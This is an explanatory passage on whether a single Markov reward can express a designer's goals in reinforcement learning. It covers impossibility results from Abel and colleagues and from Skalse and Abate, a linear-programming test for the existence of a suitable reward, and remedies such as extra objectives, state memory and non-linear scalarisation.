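Later rounds multiply all four values by the same factor, so the equation still holds. No choice of rewards or discount factor can make both acceptable policies, 12 and 21, score higher than both of the others, because the left side of the equation would then be larger than the right.

The same equation rules out the opposite task, in which the agent may take either action as long as it takes the same one in both rooms. A designer who wants two groups of patients to receive the same treatment, whichever it is, faces this problem. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task in a grid, where the agent should always move in the same direction. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, so is any policy that goes left in some cells and up in others.

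A designer can avoid this problem by settling for one acceptable policy, since it is easy to make policy 12 alone optimal. The impossibility arises only if she wants the agent to be free to choose either 12 or 21 but not to combine them.

She may also drop the requirement that all acceptable policies tie. Suppose every policy except 22 is acceptable. If the first three tie, then by the equation 22 ties with them too. But with a reward of 1 for action 1, 0 for action 2 and γ = 0.9, the values over one round are 1.9 for 11, 1 for 12, 0.9 for 21 and 0 for 22, so all three acceptable policies have higher values than 22.

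### A linear programme that finds a reward or rules one out

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies that should all tie for the best value, it works as follows:

1. List the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For every acceptable or fringe policy, compute the expected discounted visits to each state. A policy's value is the sum of these visits multiplied by the unknown rewards, so it is linear in the rewards.
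3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value from the start.
4. Require every fringe policy to score at least ε less.
5. Maximise ε.

If the maximum is positive, the solution is a suitable reward; otherwise, no suitable reward exists. The designer has to cap the size of the unknowns, as in the earlier test that maximises ε.

In the two-room example, the fringe is 11 and 22. The conditions are V₁₂ = V₂₁, V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂. Adding the last two gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2V₁₂. The right side equals V₁₂ + V₂₁, which equals V₁₁ + V₂₂, so ε cannot be positive and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

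Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can improve any non-optimal policy by changing its action in one state at a time until it reaches an optimal policy. Improvements that start from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, since the first step outside would land on the fringe, where values are lower. The optimal policy is therefore acceptable. An unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe as it improves to the optimal policy, so its value is no higher than that of some fringe policy.

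The fringe stays small, and for a single acceptable policy it gives the same comparisons as the test for a known target. To find weights instead of a new reward, a designer can use the same programme with the weights as the only unknowns.

The algorithm can fail because of states that the agent never reaches. If the acceptable set contains policy 21 but not policy 22, and the agent never enters the second room, the two policies earn the same return under every reward, so the algorithm finds no reward. The designer has to add every policy that differs from an acceptable one only in unreachable states.

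Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets contained more policies or the policies differed more from each other. Random sets are a hard test because a designer's acceptable policies usually have something in common.

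A reward that makes a policy optimal in one environment may not do so in another. Abel and colleagues give two environments in which the desired policy takes action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. These actions keep the agent in state A in the first environment and in state B in the second. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no reward based on the state alone works in both, whereas a reward for the actions themselves would.

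### Preferences over every policy

Skalse and Abate use a stricter criterion, under which a reward must rank all policies, including randomised ones, as the designer does. They prove that if any Markov reward does this for preferences over value vectors, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic order, a ranking by the worst objective, a count of how many thresholds a policy meets, or the rule "reach a minimum on one objective, then maximise the other".

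Weights can make the lexicographically best policy optimal, as the earlier theorem states, even when they cannot reproduce the whole lexicographic order. The garden is an example. With the norm ranked first, the slow detour, worth (3, 0), ranks above every policy that ever breaks the norm. A policy that takes the edge route with probability p and the detour otherwise is worth (4 + 4p, −2p). At w = 3, this mixture scores 4 − 2p, which is more than the slow detour's 3 whenever p is below 1/2. A larger w lowers that limit but never to zero, so a small enough positive p always reverses the designer's order. The detour is still optimal at any weight above 2.

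Skalse and Abate defend the higher standard by pointing out that agents in complex environments rarely find an optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The Pac-Man agents support this argument, but a designer can often tolerate some ranking errors. At w = 1,000, the mixture scores higher than the slow detour only if p is below about 0.0005, and many designers would also prefer the mixture when p is that small. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose by approximating such preferences with one reward.

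They find similar limits for two other kinds of task. One requires caution about risk, such as preferring a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward gives every possible trajectory a return that is a curved function of its original return. The other depends on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them, but the list has to change with the environment.

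### Remedies and what they cost

The mine owner could add a third objective that gives a reward of 1 for supplying both clients. The value vectors become (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (4, 4, 1), and with weights of 1 on the minerals, any weight above 2 on the new objective makes the third site optimal. The owner has to define "supplying both clients" carefully, because a fourth site worth (9.5, 0.1, 1) would also earn this reward for a token amount of the second mineral, and it would score 1.6 more than the third.

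Adding memory to the state, as automata do for the merchant's norms, solves the two-room task. If the state records the action taken in the first room, the designer can penalise repeating it. Memory also helps if the designer cares about the smaller of two totals. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent chooses between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), the first choice is better because it brings the smaller total to 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the second is better because it brings the smaller total to 5 instead of 4.

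If the state includes both totals, the agent can receive the smaller one as an ordinary reward at the end. For the mine, this reward is 4 at the third site and 0 at the other two. A coin toss between those two also has an expected reward of 0, so the third site is optimal even if the owner allows randomising. Including the totals makes the MDP larger. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, every original state becomes 10,201 states.

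Non-linear methods keep the rewards unchanged but change how the agent compares value vectors. The rule from the first section, which penalises the largest shortfall from an ideal point, picks the third site if the ideal is (10, 10), because that site's largest shortfall is 6 and each of the others has one of 10. Roijers and colleagues report that this rule has suitable weights for every Pareto-optimal policy. A threshold also works, since a submarine that counts treasure above 50 as 50 and then minimises time goes for the treasure worth 50. *gTLO* (2022) develops a deep-learning method of this non-linear kind.

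*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains one neural network to aim for whatever return the designer requests. In Deep Sea Treasure, the network found all ten solutions, while one of the two comparison methods found only the extreme ones.

With these methods, the designer has to control the learning algorithm, because non-linear scores generally don't add up over time as weighted rewards do.

### Is a single reward enough?

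Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Its defenders have several replies to the examples above.

Skalse and Abate accept that a designer who knows which policy she wants can always write a reward that makes it optimal. They consider the question of whether such a reward exists trivial, so they ask instead whether a reward can reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies.

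Another reply is that the examples keep the definition of the state fixed. With enough memory in the state, a single reward can express the two rooms, the constant direction and the smaller of two totals. Abel and colleagues agree that their results depend on the restriction to Markov rewards, but they doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

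A third reply is that the preferences themselves are questionable. Suppose the mine owner is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10) but strictly prefers a coin toss between them because it averages (5, 5). These preferences violate a standard axiom of decision theory, under which someone indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent between either outcome and a lottery over them. According to Skalse and Abate, three groups of researchers, including Bowling and colleagues in *Settling the reward hypothesis* (2022), have worked out which further axioms allow a Markov reward to represent a designer's preferences. The reward hypothesis then holds for designers who accept the axioms, but someone who tosses a coin to be fair to two clients may reasonably reject them.

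In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that the user ultimately wants to maximise a single number, but argue that it can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable to state the problem with a single objective when the agent has to learn. The mine owner's case supports both points. A single reward equal to the smaller of the two totals produces the preferred policy, but the owner has to know before training that the smaller total is what matters, and no weighting of the two original rewards would have revealed this.
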